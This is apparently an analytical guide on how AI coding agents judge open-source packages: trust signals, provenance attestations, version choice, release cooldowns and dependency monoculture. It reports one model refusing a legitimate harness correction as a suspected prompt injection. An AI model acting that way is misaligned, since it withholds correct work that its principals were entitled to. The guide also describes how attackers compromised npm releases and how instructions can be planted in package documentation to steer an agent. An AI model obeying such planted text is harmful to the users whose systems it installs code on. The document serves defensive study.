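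Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories had packages in a registry, and 22 of those were spam or phishing. Judging by this data, which ends in 2024, an agent that installs from npm or PyPI is therefore unlikely to encounter malware with bought stars. The risk is greater for an agent that copies code directly from GitHub. One of the researchers works for Socket, a security vendor that has added the detector to its product.

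The dates when a package received its stars are more useful than the total. Swierzy and colleagues rate a measure's history as the hardest thing to fake, and He and colleagues found that bought stars attracted extra real ones for less than two months. Steady growth over several years is therefore better evidence that a package can be trusted than a single jump.

### Downloads and dependents

Download counts are even easier to inflate. Swierzy and colleagues found a free tool that repeatedly downloads an npm package, and no sign that npm limits how many downloads it counts from one computer. Honest projects have inflated counts too, because automated builds often fetch the same package on every run.

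Malicious packages can also accumulate downloads over time. In *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, Arghire (2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The packages averaged 5,000 downloads, so a rule that accepts any package with a thousand downloads could have let some of them through.

An attacker can inflate a package's number of dependents, the packages that require it, by publishing those dependents too, so a high number doesn't necessarily show that other developers chose the package. In 2024 a scheme called tea began offering rewards to open-source projects according to their impact, which it measured partly by dependents. Swierzy and colleagues then identified 71,710 spam packages on npm, about 2% of the registry. They checked 100 of these by hand and found no mistakes. Of the 1,000 packages with the most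 direct dependents, 532 were spam.

Counting indirect dependents as well as direct ones kept every spam package out of the top 1,000. Checking which projects depend on a package is still better than counting them. If a project the agent already trusts requires the package, that project's maintainers are risking their own users' safety on it. A mismatch between dependents and downloads is also a warning sign. Many of the spam packages had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

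### Age, maintainers and releases

The registry records when a package first appeared, so an attacker can't backdate it. But an attacker can publish a package and wait for it to age, as the long-running npm campaign shows. Commit dates on GitHub are much weaker evidence of a package's age, because a maintainer can create a false history and upload it all at once.

A package with several maintainers is less likely to be abandoned, though each extra account gives attackers another target. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supplied 82% of the signal in Raj and Sahu's detector for invented package names. These features separated real names from invented ones in a small test, but they would probably do much worse against an attacker who knew about them, because an attacker can easily add both maintainers and a link.

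Release history shows whether anyone still fixes bugs, and it is one of the few registry signals that may change after a takeover. In the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, each affected package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart, according to GitLab's advisory. An agent should look more closely at an unusual burst of releases, or at a release after years without any. But honest maintainers also publish in bursts, often to fix a mistake.

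### Security advisories and Scorecard

An advisory is a public notice that a version of a package has a flaw or contains malware, so it is strong evidence against that version. The absence of advisories is weaker evidence in a package's favor, because it may only mean that nobody has looked. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that, for eight malicious npm packages, advisories left some threats uncovered. Several old advisories with prompt fixes can be a good sign, since they show that people report problems and the maintainers respond.

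Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), scores GitHub repositories from 0 to 10 on security practices such as reviewing code before merging it. Studies disagree about whether a high score predicts better security. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that packages with better practices had more reported vulnerabilities. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) attributes that result to a small sample of 2,422 packages and incomplete vulnerability data. Another possible explanation is that careful projects may find and report more of their own flaws.

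Zahan and Williams examined about 146,000 npm packages and included flaws in each project's dependencies. Projects with higher total scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies faster, even when the study compared similar projects. They also seemed to replace vulnerable dependencies faster, but other features of the projects may explain that. Code review and active maintenance were among the practices most strongly linked to the results, but some of those links were to worse results.

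None of those outcomes measures whether a package is malicious. An attacker can add a licence and a security policy in minutes, or link a package to somebody else's repository and get its score. Scorecard also can't score a package without a known GitHub repository, and 41% of the 2.1 million npm packages that Zahan and Williams started with lacked one. The agent can learn more from individual checks, such as the one for dangerous patterns in a project's GitHub Actions workflows, the scripts that test and release its code.

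### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source and build process that produced a release. On npm, it usually comes from trusted publishing, in which the maintainer specifies which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts instead of a password. The attestation records the repository, workflow and branch. People normally can't create an attestation for a repository they don't control, so it is good evidence that the package comes from the project named in the attestation.

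A missing attestation can also expose a takeover. In the 2026 attack on Axios, a popular library for web requests, the attackers used a stolen token to publish their own versions. These lacked the attestations that genuine Axios releases carry, according to AutoDoc Security Notes, an unsigned blog.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to TanStack's own account, reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). These versions carried valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project that sets the standard for attestations, explains why.

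The attackers proposed a change to a TanStack repository, and an unsafe workflow ran their code with the repository's permissions. That code planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files, which took the workflow's identity token from memory and published the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, because the build had run there. But an attestation can't prove that the maintainers intended to release the code.

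The SLSA project blames the build platform, which didn't keep one build from interfering with another or keep the signing identity out of reach. A platform that met the standard's third level would have blocked this route, but npm's attestations meet only the second. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it acknowledges that even the third level can't show whether the source code is safe. It also notes that both workflow runs that published the malware ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check for them.

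A valid attestation can sometimes contain evidence of an attack. In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages, again with valid attestations. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an article for the security vendor BoostSecurity, explains that npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. The attackers had used a maintainer's compromised account to put a counterfeit workflow on a throwaway branch. The attestations recorded that branch, so anyone who compared it with the branch used for an earlier release could have seen the difference. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

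A flaw in trusted publishing could even have let attackers produce valid attestations without a break-in. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm identified the approved repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish from it. The security firm Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and demonstrated the attack on one of its own. The attestation named the attacker's repository, which had the same address as the one the maintainer had approved.

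The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) gives a narrower condition, that the approved repository had never published the package. npm's documentation confirms that the first successful publication ties the approval to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker's release could therefore have been the first with an attestation, and an agent that treats a first attestation as an improvement would have preferred it. GitHub, which owns npm, announced on 2 October that unused approvals now expire after 48 hours. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

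A missing attestation is weak evidence of danger. Releases from private repositories don't get one, and Commit, which produces its own package scores, reports in *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* that about half of the 27 most downloaded npm packages don't use the feature. The OpenJS Foundation said trusted publishing was not yet ready for critical projects, partly because maintainers had to set up each package by hand. GitHub has since added a way to set up packages in bulk (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026).

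The most useful comparison is between a new release and the package's past releases. If the new release lacks attestations that earlier ones always had, or comes from a different repository, workflow or branch, the agent should wait for the maintainers to explain the change. An unchanged record is reassuring, but the compromised TanStack releases would have passed this test.

### Install scripts and the code itself

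An install script is code that runs when a package is installed. Some packages need one to compile parts of themselves for the user's computer, so its presence isn't proof of malice. A date parser has no obvious need for one, though, and a script that first appears in a minor update deserves a close look.

Even if install scripts are blocked, malicious code can still run when the program imports the package. GitHub also warned in February 2026 that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts disabled. The setting `--allow-git=none` prevents this.

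Reading the code is the most direct check, and agents can do it much faster than people. The agent should read the archive the registry delivers, since it may differ from the code on GitHub. For an update, it can compare the new archive with the last trusted one and read only the changes. Either way, it can unpack the archive without installing it, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

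Attackers can hide what code does or have it download the harmful part later. A supposed blockchain application described by He and colleagues used a concealed command to run a heavily disguised script that stole cryptocurrency. If an agent can't explain why a package contains unreadable code or contacts an unfamiliar server, it should reject the package. It also has to inspect the package's comments and documentation without following any instructions in them, because an attacker may have written them to direct the agent.

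Agents can look up most of these signals for free. Google's deps.dev combines data on dependencies, source repositories and Scorecard results, and OSV collects advisories from many databases.

| Signal | Where an agent can find it | Value against new malware | Value against a hijacked package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | GitHub's API, with dates | Low | None |
| Downloads | Registry statistics | Low | None |
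| Dependents | deps.dev | Good if the agent trusts the dependents | None |
| Age | Registry | Some, against recent fakes | None |
| Maintainers | Registry | Low | Some, if the list has just changed |
| Release history | Registry | Some | Some, if a release breaks the pattern |
| Advisories | OSV | High if listed | High if listed |
| Scorecard | deps.dev, or the tool itself | Low | Some, if it reveals unsafe workflows |
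| Attestation | Registry page for the release | Confirms the source | High if missing or changed |
| Install scripts | Downloaded archive | Some | High if new and unexplained |
| Code | Downloaded archive | High if readable | High, especially a comparison with the last release |

### MCP servers and agent skills

An MCP server that the agent installs from npm or PyPI has all of these signals, but a server that runs on its operator's computers has far fewer, because the agent can't inspect an archive and the operator can change the code without publishing a new version. For a server like this, the agent has to rely mostly on who the operator is and on limiting the data it sends.

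Skills are harder to judge by reputation. Age helps little, since most of the public skills Jia and colleagues studied in 2026 were less than three months old. Many skills sit in shared GitHub repositories, where stars and Scorecard results apply to the whole repository and may not help in judging a single skill. Widespread copying isn't evidence of quality either, as the spread of the invented react-codeshift command showed.

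A skill is often short enough for an agent to read in full before loading it. The agent should also read any scripts and other skills that the skill uses, since these can bring in packages of their own. A skill that tells the agent to download instructions from a website on every run is more like a remote server, since its author can change those instructions after the agent has checked the skill.

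### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule shows how to combine several pieces of evidence. It starts with the odds that a package is malicious and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each signal:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of malicious packages that have the signal divided by the share of legitimate packages that have it. A signal with a ratio below 1 makes malice less likely.

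Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar package through a web search, and 2% of packages found this way are malicious. The starting odds that this one is malicious are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Signal | Malicious packages with it | Legitimate packages with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 stars | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |
| More than 10,000 monthly downloads | 10% | 50% | 1/5 |

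The package has both the stars and the downloads. The stars change the odds to 1 to 196, a risk of about 0.5%. If the agent then multiplies by the ratio for downloads, it gets 1 to 980, or about 0.1%.

That second step is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that among malicious packages, those with many stars are no more likely than the rest to have many downloads, and the same is true among legitimate packages. This is doubtful, because an attacker who buys stars can also use a script to inflate downloads, and a legitimate package that becomes popular gains both.

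Suppose instead that, among packages with more than 500 stars, 80% of the malicious ones and 80% of the legitimate ones also have more than 10,000 downloads. Once the agent knows about the stars, the likelihood ratio for downloads is 80% divided by 80%, or 1, so the downloads add no information and the risk stays at 0.5%. By treating the signals as independent, the agent underestimated the risk by a factor of five.

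Popularity signals probably overlap only partly. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) found that most npm popularity measures weren't strongly correlated, although it didn't compare malicious packages with legitimate ones. Without that comparison, an agent should count stars and downloads as roughly one piece of evidence and look for a second that an attacker would have to fake separately, such as a recommendation in the documentation of a project it already trusts.

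The calculation also covers only packages that were malicious from the start. To judge whether someone has taken over a legitimate package, the agent needs different starting odds and evidence about the release itself. The stars would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, or above 1 if attackers prefer famous packages.

### More access requires more evidence

Whether a risk of 0.5% is acceptable depends on what the code could damage. If p is the probability that the package is malicious, L is the loss if it is, and B is the benefit of using it, installing the package makes sense roughly when p × L is less than B, so the highest acceptable risk is about B/L.

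Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the package saves $50 of work. In a sandbox with no network connection and no passwords, a malicious package might waste $500 of someone's time, so the agent could accept up to a 10% chance that the package is malicious. On a computer that holds the keys to the company's cloud account, the loss might be $25,000, and the limit falls to 0.2%. A package with a 0.5% chance of being malicious is therefore acceptable in the sandbox but not on that computer. With the mistaken figure of 0.1%, the agent would have installed it in both places.

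The agent can look for better evidence or give the code less access, which is often easier. Access depends on where the code runs as well as on its purpose. A simple date parser installed on a developer's computer may be able to read the same keys as a tool that manages the cloud account.

The risk also depends on how many packages agents install. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom is promoting its own security research, and many of these installations presumably repeat familiar packages. But if even 20 a month were new packages, each with a 0.5% chance of being malicious, agents on a developer's computer would install about one malicious package a year.

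When an agent installs many packages, the harness should run the quick checks automatically and save the slower ones for code with dangerous access. For a package confined to a sandbox, the identity checks and an advisory search may be enough. A library that handles customer data should also have a credible history, no unexplained install script and, preferably, some dependents that the agent already trusts. If the code can reach cloud keys, publish software or move money, the agent should read the code that will run and compare the release with earlier ones. If it can't understand the code well enough, it should withhold that access, however popular the package is.

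## Choosing which version to install

After an agent decides to trust a package, it still has to pick a release, and the release can be wrong in four ways. A stale version is a declared version that doesn't resolve to the latest stable release. In October 2026, when the latest release of `requests` was 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` was stale but `requests>=2.31.0` was not, because it lets the installer fetch the newest release. A known-vulnerable version has a published security flaw when the agent chooses it. A newly compromised version is a malicious release that nobody has reported yet. An incompatible version doesn't work with the project's language version or its other packages.

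Updating usually fixes a stale or vulnerable version, but it can also bring in a compromised or incompatible one. A stale version may still be safe, and even the latest version may have a known flaw.

### Why remembered versions are old

A model's training data contains no releases from after it was collected, and it covers older releases better than recent ones because the older ones have had years to appear in tutorials and manifests. Researchers have also had those years to find flaws in them. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that ten models tended to write the same vulnerable versions, with requests 2.31.0 among the most common for at least nine of them, so switching models helps little. Better prompts didn't solve the problem either, and the study recommends checking versions with outside tools.

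Sharma and colleagues also counted how often their two agents declared a stale version. The table covers the runs in which the agent declared the expected package.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
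| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. A workflow file names each action and its version in a line such as `actions/checkout@v4`, and no install command looks up the current version. Both agents wrote the line from memory when the latest release was 7.0.1. The tag `v4` moves to newer releases within version 4, so it is less out of date than an exact version would be.

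Elsewhere, the result depended mainly on whether the agent looked the version up. Commands such as `npm install` and `uv add` fetch the latest release by default, and neither agent declared a stale npm or PyPI package. For Java, DeepSeek typed most library versions from memory. Looking up the version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated search index, and once chose MySQL connector 9.7.0 "for predictability" after seeing that 26.7.0 was the latest.

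Some of the stale versions were good choices. Both agents used an old release of a Go library because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. In most runs of a task that targeted Java 7, they chose a Kotlin release from before Kotlin dropped support for Java 7. The study still counts these versions as stale. It also doesn't report how many of the stale versions had known flaws, so the 29% and 39% figures don't measure how often the agents made dangerous choices.

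### A hook that checks the registry

Sharma and colleagues also built a hook, called YUL, that checks package versions when an agent tries to write a manifest or run an install command that names a version. The hook looks up each package in its registry and blocks the action if the package doesn't exist, the version is older than the latest release, or the allowed range excludes that release. The agent then gets a message such as "numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4" and tries again.

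The researchers repeated all the tasks with the hook installed. Opus again tried to declare stale versions in 42 runs and DeepSeek in 54, coincidentally the same counts as before. Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of those runs and DeepSeek in 52. Two of Opus's three exceptions involved a part of the Rust manifest that the hook couldn't read, and in the third, Opus deliberately chose an older version for compatibility.

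DeepSeek failed twice because it did not trust the hook's corrections. The hook recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs the model treated the recommendation as a possible prompt injection, an attacker's instruction hidden in text that the model reads. It usually accepted the correction eventually, in one case after comparing the suggested commits with GitHub's official tags. But in one run it rejected the correction and maintained that "v7 doesn't exist".

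Opus never expressed this suspicion, probably because of its harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its system prompt tells the model to treat such feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode, which ran DeepSeek, returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. A harness should therefore label the messages from its own checks. It should also keep package descriptions and other outside text out of those messages, since an attacker's text would otherwise be presented to the model as coming from the user.

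The hook's more basic weakness is that it treats the latest release as the right one. With the hook installed, all three stale Go runs ended on the latest release, so the hook may have overridden sound reasons for using an older one. If the newest release in the registry is malicious, the hook would direct agents to install it. A better hook would require the newest compatible version that has no known flaw and has been public for long enough.

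### Versions with known flaws

Singla and colleagues checked whether the dependency versions in real pull requests already had published vulnerabilities. Agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies, of which 924 (2.46%) were vulnerable. Humans added or updated 40,110, of which 659 (1.64%) were vulnerable. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the humans'.

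The agents' choices were also harder to repair. In 37% of cases, compared with 13% for humans, the nearest patched release had a new major version number, which signals that existing code may stop working. Across all their changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while humans fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But critical flaws were about equally common, at 7.7 per thousand dependencies for agents and 7.6 for humans.

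These figures don't show that using an agent causes worse choices, because the agents and humans may have done different work. Someone assigned to update vulnerable packages will fix far more flaws than someone adding a feature. Agents may also have worked more often on old projects that can't use current releases, which would explain both the vulnerable versions and the difficult repairs. A few very large pull requests could also shift the rates. To isolate the agent's effect, researchers would have to give agents and people the same tasks in the same projects.

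These agents are also more than a year old, and Codex opened 65% of their pull requests, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Newer agents may still have the problem, since no agent in Bagmar and Saraf's 2026 tests refused a vulnerable version that the project had pinned.

Advisories can take years to appear. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that the median flaw became public about 71 months after the release of the first affected version. The newest release may also contain old, undisclosed flaws, so a project has to check for advisories again after installation.

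### How quickly people catch malicious releases

An agent that always installs the latest release gets every published fix. Waiting for a set period after each release, called a cooldown, gives people time to catch malicious releases, which they usually do quickly. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that together had over two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were online for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

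*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of existing packages. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. The paper also examines 4,229 malicious versions listed in npm advisories.

| Waiting period | Releases kept out, of 41 | Listed versions with an advisory by then |
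|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The 41 releases probably make waiting look better than it is, because they come from well-documented attacks, mostly on popular packages that many people watch. The advisory figures probably make waiting look worse than it is, because npm often removes a release before anyone publishes the advisory. Both suggest that the first day of waiting matters most.

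Waiting also did better than comparing attestations. The npm-compatible package manager pnpm has an optional policy that rejects a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for earlier releases. This policy would have caught 17 of the 41 releases, while a one-day wait would have caught 36. Using both would have kept out all 41, though the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the policy by adding evidence of their own.

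A waiting period doesn't help against code designed to stay hidden for months, or against the npm packages that collected downloads for years. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that it also doesn't protect against accidental flaws, which can go unnoticed long after the wait ends. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period delays urgent fixes along with attacks. These objections are sound, though both companies sell products that check dependencies.

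*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install malware first and get hacked. This would be decisive if only victims discovered attacks. Security researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases, and they can find attacks before anyone is hacked. But nobody seems to have measured how many attacks they catch first, so waiting may work less well if everyone does it.

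### What package managers do now

Waiting periods for new releases have become common since 2025. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a routine update but proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) surveys other tools, and pnpm waits one day by default, according to Kochan's *pnpm 11.0*.

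| Tool | Waiting period | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days by default | Security updates don't wait |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day by default | `pnpm audit --fix` exempts the first patched version |
| npm | Optional | The user lists exempt packages |
| uv (Python) | Optional | The user changes the setting for one package |
| Bundler (Ruby) | Optional | The user sets the wait to 0 |
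| Hex (Elixir) | Optional | The wait ends if the installed version has an advisory |
| Cargo (Rust) | Experimental | The user requests an exact version |
| Go | Under discussion | Not applicable |

Dependabot's waiting period doesn't protect a developer whose agent runs `npm install` itself, so the agent's package manager needs one too. By default, pnpm avoids versions less than a day old, but it installs one anyway if no older version is suitable. The default therefore won't stop a package that an attacker registered an hour ago under a name that models invent. In recent versions of pnpm, users can make the waiting period strict by setting it explicitly.

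Few projects turned on Dependabot's waiting period before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, or 9%, had done so by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64% were seven days. That isn't good evidence that seven days is best, because at least 43 of the projects acted on a warning from a security checker, typically zizmor, which by default flags anything shorter than seven days.

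### Comparing the two risks

An agent can decide whether to wait by comparing the expected loss from each choice. Let p be the probability that a release was malicious when it came out, and M the loss from installing it if it was. S(t) is the share of malicious releases that nobody has caught t days after publication. If the agent installs a release that is a days old, the expected loss is

p × S(a) × M

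If the agent waits w more days, people may catch a malicious release in the meantime, but the project has to do without the update:

p × S(a + w) × M + w × (h × V + c)

Here h is the daily probability that an attacker exploits a flaw that the release would fix, V is the loss if that happens, and c is the daily cost of doing without the release's other improvements. Waiting is better when

p × [S(a) − S(a + w)] × M > w × (h × V + c)

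The left side is the benefit of waiting and the right side is the cost. (An exact calculation would also allow for the fact that nobody has removed the release so far, but when p is small this hardly changes the result.)

The benefit of waiting shrinks as a release gets older. This example uses invented values for p (1 in 10,000) and M ($25,000, the loss used earlier for a computer with cloud keys), but S comes from Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases. For a brand-new release, a three-day wait keeps out 40 of the 41, which is worth 0.0001 × 40/41 × $25,000, or about $2.44. At most five of the 41 were still online after two days, and only one was by the third day. The last day of the wait is therefore worth at most 0.0001 × 4/41 × $25,000, or about 24 cents.

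In practice, an agent can choose a version in five steps.

1. Find the limits set by the project's language version, its other packages and its existing version rules.
2. Rule out versions with known flaws or malware.
3. Choose the newest remaining version that has passed the waiting period.
4. If every version without a known flaw is too new, compare the two risks.
5. Install the version with the package manager, record it in the lock file and run the tests. If it isn't the latest stable release, tell the developer why.

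### Two releases, both two days old

Suppose a project has a three-day waiting period, and an agent notices a two-day-old release of a library the project uses. If the release is routine, with some new features that nobody needs yet, waiting still carries a small risk because the release may contain an unannounced security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that maintainers of Java packages sometimes release a fix before disclosing the flaw, and that projects using those packages usually don't install the fix before the disclosure.

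If h is one in a million and V is also $25,000, waiting another day costs 2.5 cents and is worth up to 24 cents, so the agent should keep the current version. But the margin is small enough that if the developer needed one of the new features and a day's delay cost even $1, installing now would be better by this calculation. In that case, the agent should ask for an exception, because the project's rule takes priority over rough estimates.

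In the second case, the release fixes a published flaw in code that the project exposes to the internet, and attackers are already exploiting the flaw elsewhere. If h is 1 in 1,000, waiting one more day costs $25, about a hundred times what the wait is worth. Waiting would make sense only if the release had more than about a 1% chance of being malicious, so the agent should try to install the release today. If the project never runs the flawed code, h may be close to zero, and the agent can wait the extra day.

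The values of h are assumptions, and the second decision depends heavily on them. With these losses, the two choices are about equal when h is 1 in 100,000. An agent can't measure h that precisely, but it can find out whether the project uses the flawed code, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether anyone has reported attacks.

Before installing a security fix, the agent should confirm that an advisory names that version as patched, and compare its code with the previous release. A missing attestation shouldn't rule it out. In 2023, a maintainer of the npm package semver published a security fix for an older version by hand, without the usual attestation. When Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's policy on 1,000 popular packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of that legitimate fix.

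Any exception to the waiting period should cover only the exact version the agent has checked. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of Axios. Its maintainers published version 0.30.3 without an attestation, so pnpm's policy blocked that version. A user who then exempted every version of Axios would also have let in 0.30.4, which came from an attacker.

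## What happens to open-source software when many agents choose alike

A library that is a sound choice for one project can still cause trouble if nearly every agent picks it. Newer rivals may never find users, and one malicious release could reach many programs on the same day. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, points out that audits of AI advice usually check whether it suits the person receiving it, and rarely cover what happens when many people take the same acceptable advice.

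### The feedback loop, link by link

The main worry is a feedback loop. When agents choose a library, more public code uses it. The library then appears more often in the training data of later language models, so agents built on those models choose it again. Researchers have measured some of these links, but others are inferences.

Experiments have measured popularity bias, the first link, though mostly in older models. There is also good evidence that AI writes enough public code to matter. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise machine-written Python and estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the functions that US contributors added on GitHub. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) counted only commits that declare AI help, in 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used packages.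 The share of such commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

The best test of whether AI narrows the range of dependencies comes from the early history of GitHub Copilot, which at that time completed code as people typed. It fully supported Python but not R, and in October 2021 the number of people with access jumped from under 5,000 to about 100,000. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, compared the two languages before and after, using 1,351 packages published for both. One of the measures was the effective number of packages:

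N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is package i's share of all dependencies. If every package has the same share, N equals the number of packages. N shrinks as dependencies concentrate on fewer packages. The exponent, known as entropy, fell by 0.030 in Python relative to R. That multiplies N by about 0.97, a loss of 28 effective packages out of 961.

A 3% narrowing is small, and other changes in Python after 2021 may explain part of it. But a separate comparison of Rust with Haskell found a larger fall, of 0.055. Batikas calls the estimate a lower bound because agents now write the manifest themselves. It may not be one, since agents can also search a registry, which autocomplete couldn't do.

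The link from public code to later models is mostly inferred, because model developers rarely publish their training data. Laboratory tests of this loop are more extreme than real life. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers trained a code model on 50,000 Python samples, then trained each of ten generations on the output of the one before, and performance declined. But *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding or keeping enough human data prevented this kind of collapse. These experiments measured general quality and variety, not how often particular libraries were used.

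It is also unclear whether more exposure makes a model choose a library more often. Blankenstein and colleagues raised one service's share by giving a small model a large number of articles about it. But Batikas found that how often the model suggested a package predicted which packages gained after Copilot arrived, while how often a package appeared in training data did not. The model suggested packages in the most depended-on quarter 2.33 times as often. Something other than raw counts in the training data must shape those suggestions, so a library can become more common in public code without agents favouring it more.

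None of these studies follows a library through the whole loop, and use was concentrated in a few packages long before coding agents existed. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found that under 17% of the packages that others required attracted over 80% of the dependencies, and that the inequality was growing. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that 0.4% of libraries, about 17, made up half of all imports in Python code posted on Stack Overflow.

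People may also spread popular libraries by copying one another, but a field experiment casts doubt on the simplest version of this idea. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought GitHub stars for randomly chosen new Python packages and found no effect on downloads.

### A formula for the loop

Suppose two libraries do the same job and one of them has a share s of existing code. Agents choose it with probability

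P = s^a / (s^a + (1 − s)^a)

The exponent a describes how agents respond to popularity. If a is 1, they choose each library as often as existing code uses it. If a is above 1, they exaggerate the leader's advantage. For example, if a is 1.5 and the leader has a 60% share, its new share is 0.6^1.5 / (0.6^1.5 + 0.4^1.5) = 0.465 / (0.465 + 0.253), or about 65%. The table shows three rounds of this calculation.

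| Assumption | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, all code replaced each round | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| a = 1.5, all code replaced each round | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| a = 1.5, a tenth of code replaced each round | 60% | 60.5% | 61% | 61.5% |
| a = 0.5, all code replaced each round | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

Replacing less code slows the loop, but the leader still eventually takes everything as long as a stays above 1.

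The formula leaves out quality, which matters most for new libraries. One way to add it is to multiply a library's odds, s/(1 − s), by a factor q in each round. Suppose agents would choose a newcomer twice as often as its rival if both were equally common, so q is 2. With a = 1.5, the newcomer grows only if it already has more than 20% of the code, and below that it shrinks despite being better. With a = 1.1, the threshold is only about 0.1%, and with a = 1 there is none. The size of a therefore determines whether the loop can keep out better libraries, and none of these studies measures it.

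The formula also leaves out people who choose libraries themselves and agents that read current documentation instead of relying on memory. It assumes that a library's share of training data equals its share of public code. It omits chance, which can remove rare options even when a is 1. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die that is rolled ten times without showing a 2. If the die is then reweighted to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again.

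### How much better AI works with popular technology

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, named after the saying that the rich get richer, tested whether AI gives popular technologies an advantage. The researchers asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, in nine languages. LeetCode's judging system marked the resulting 135,495 programs. The table shows how often the first attempt passed for three of the models and seven of the languages.

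| Language | GitHub repositories with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.7% | 45.5% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

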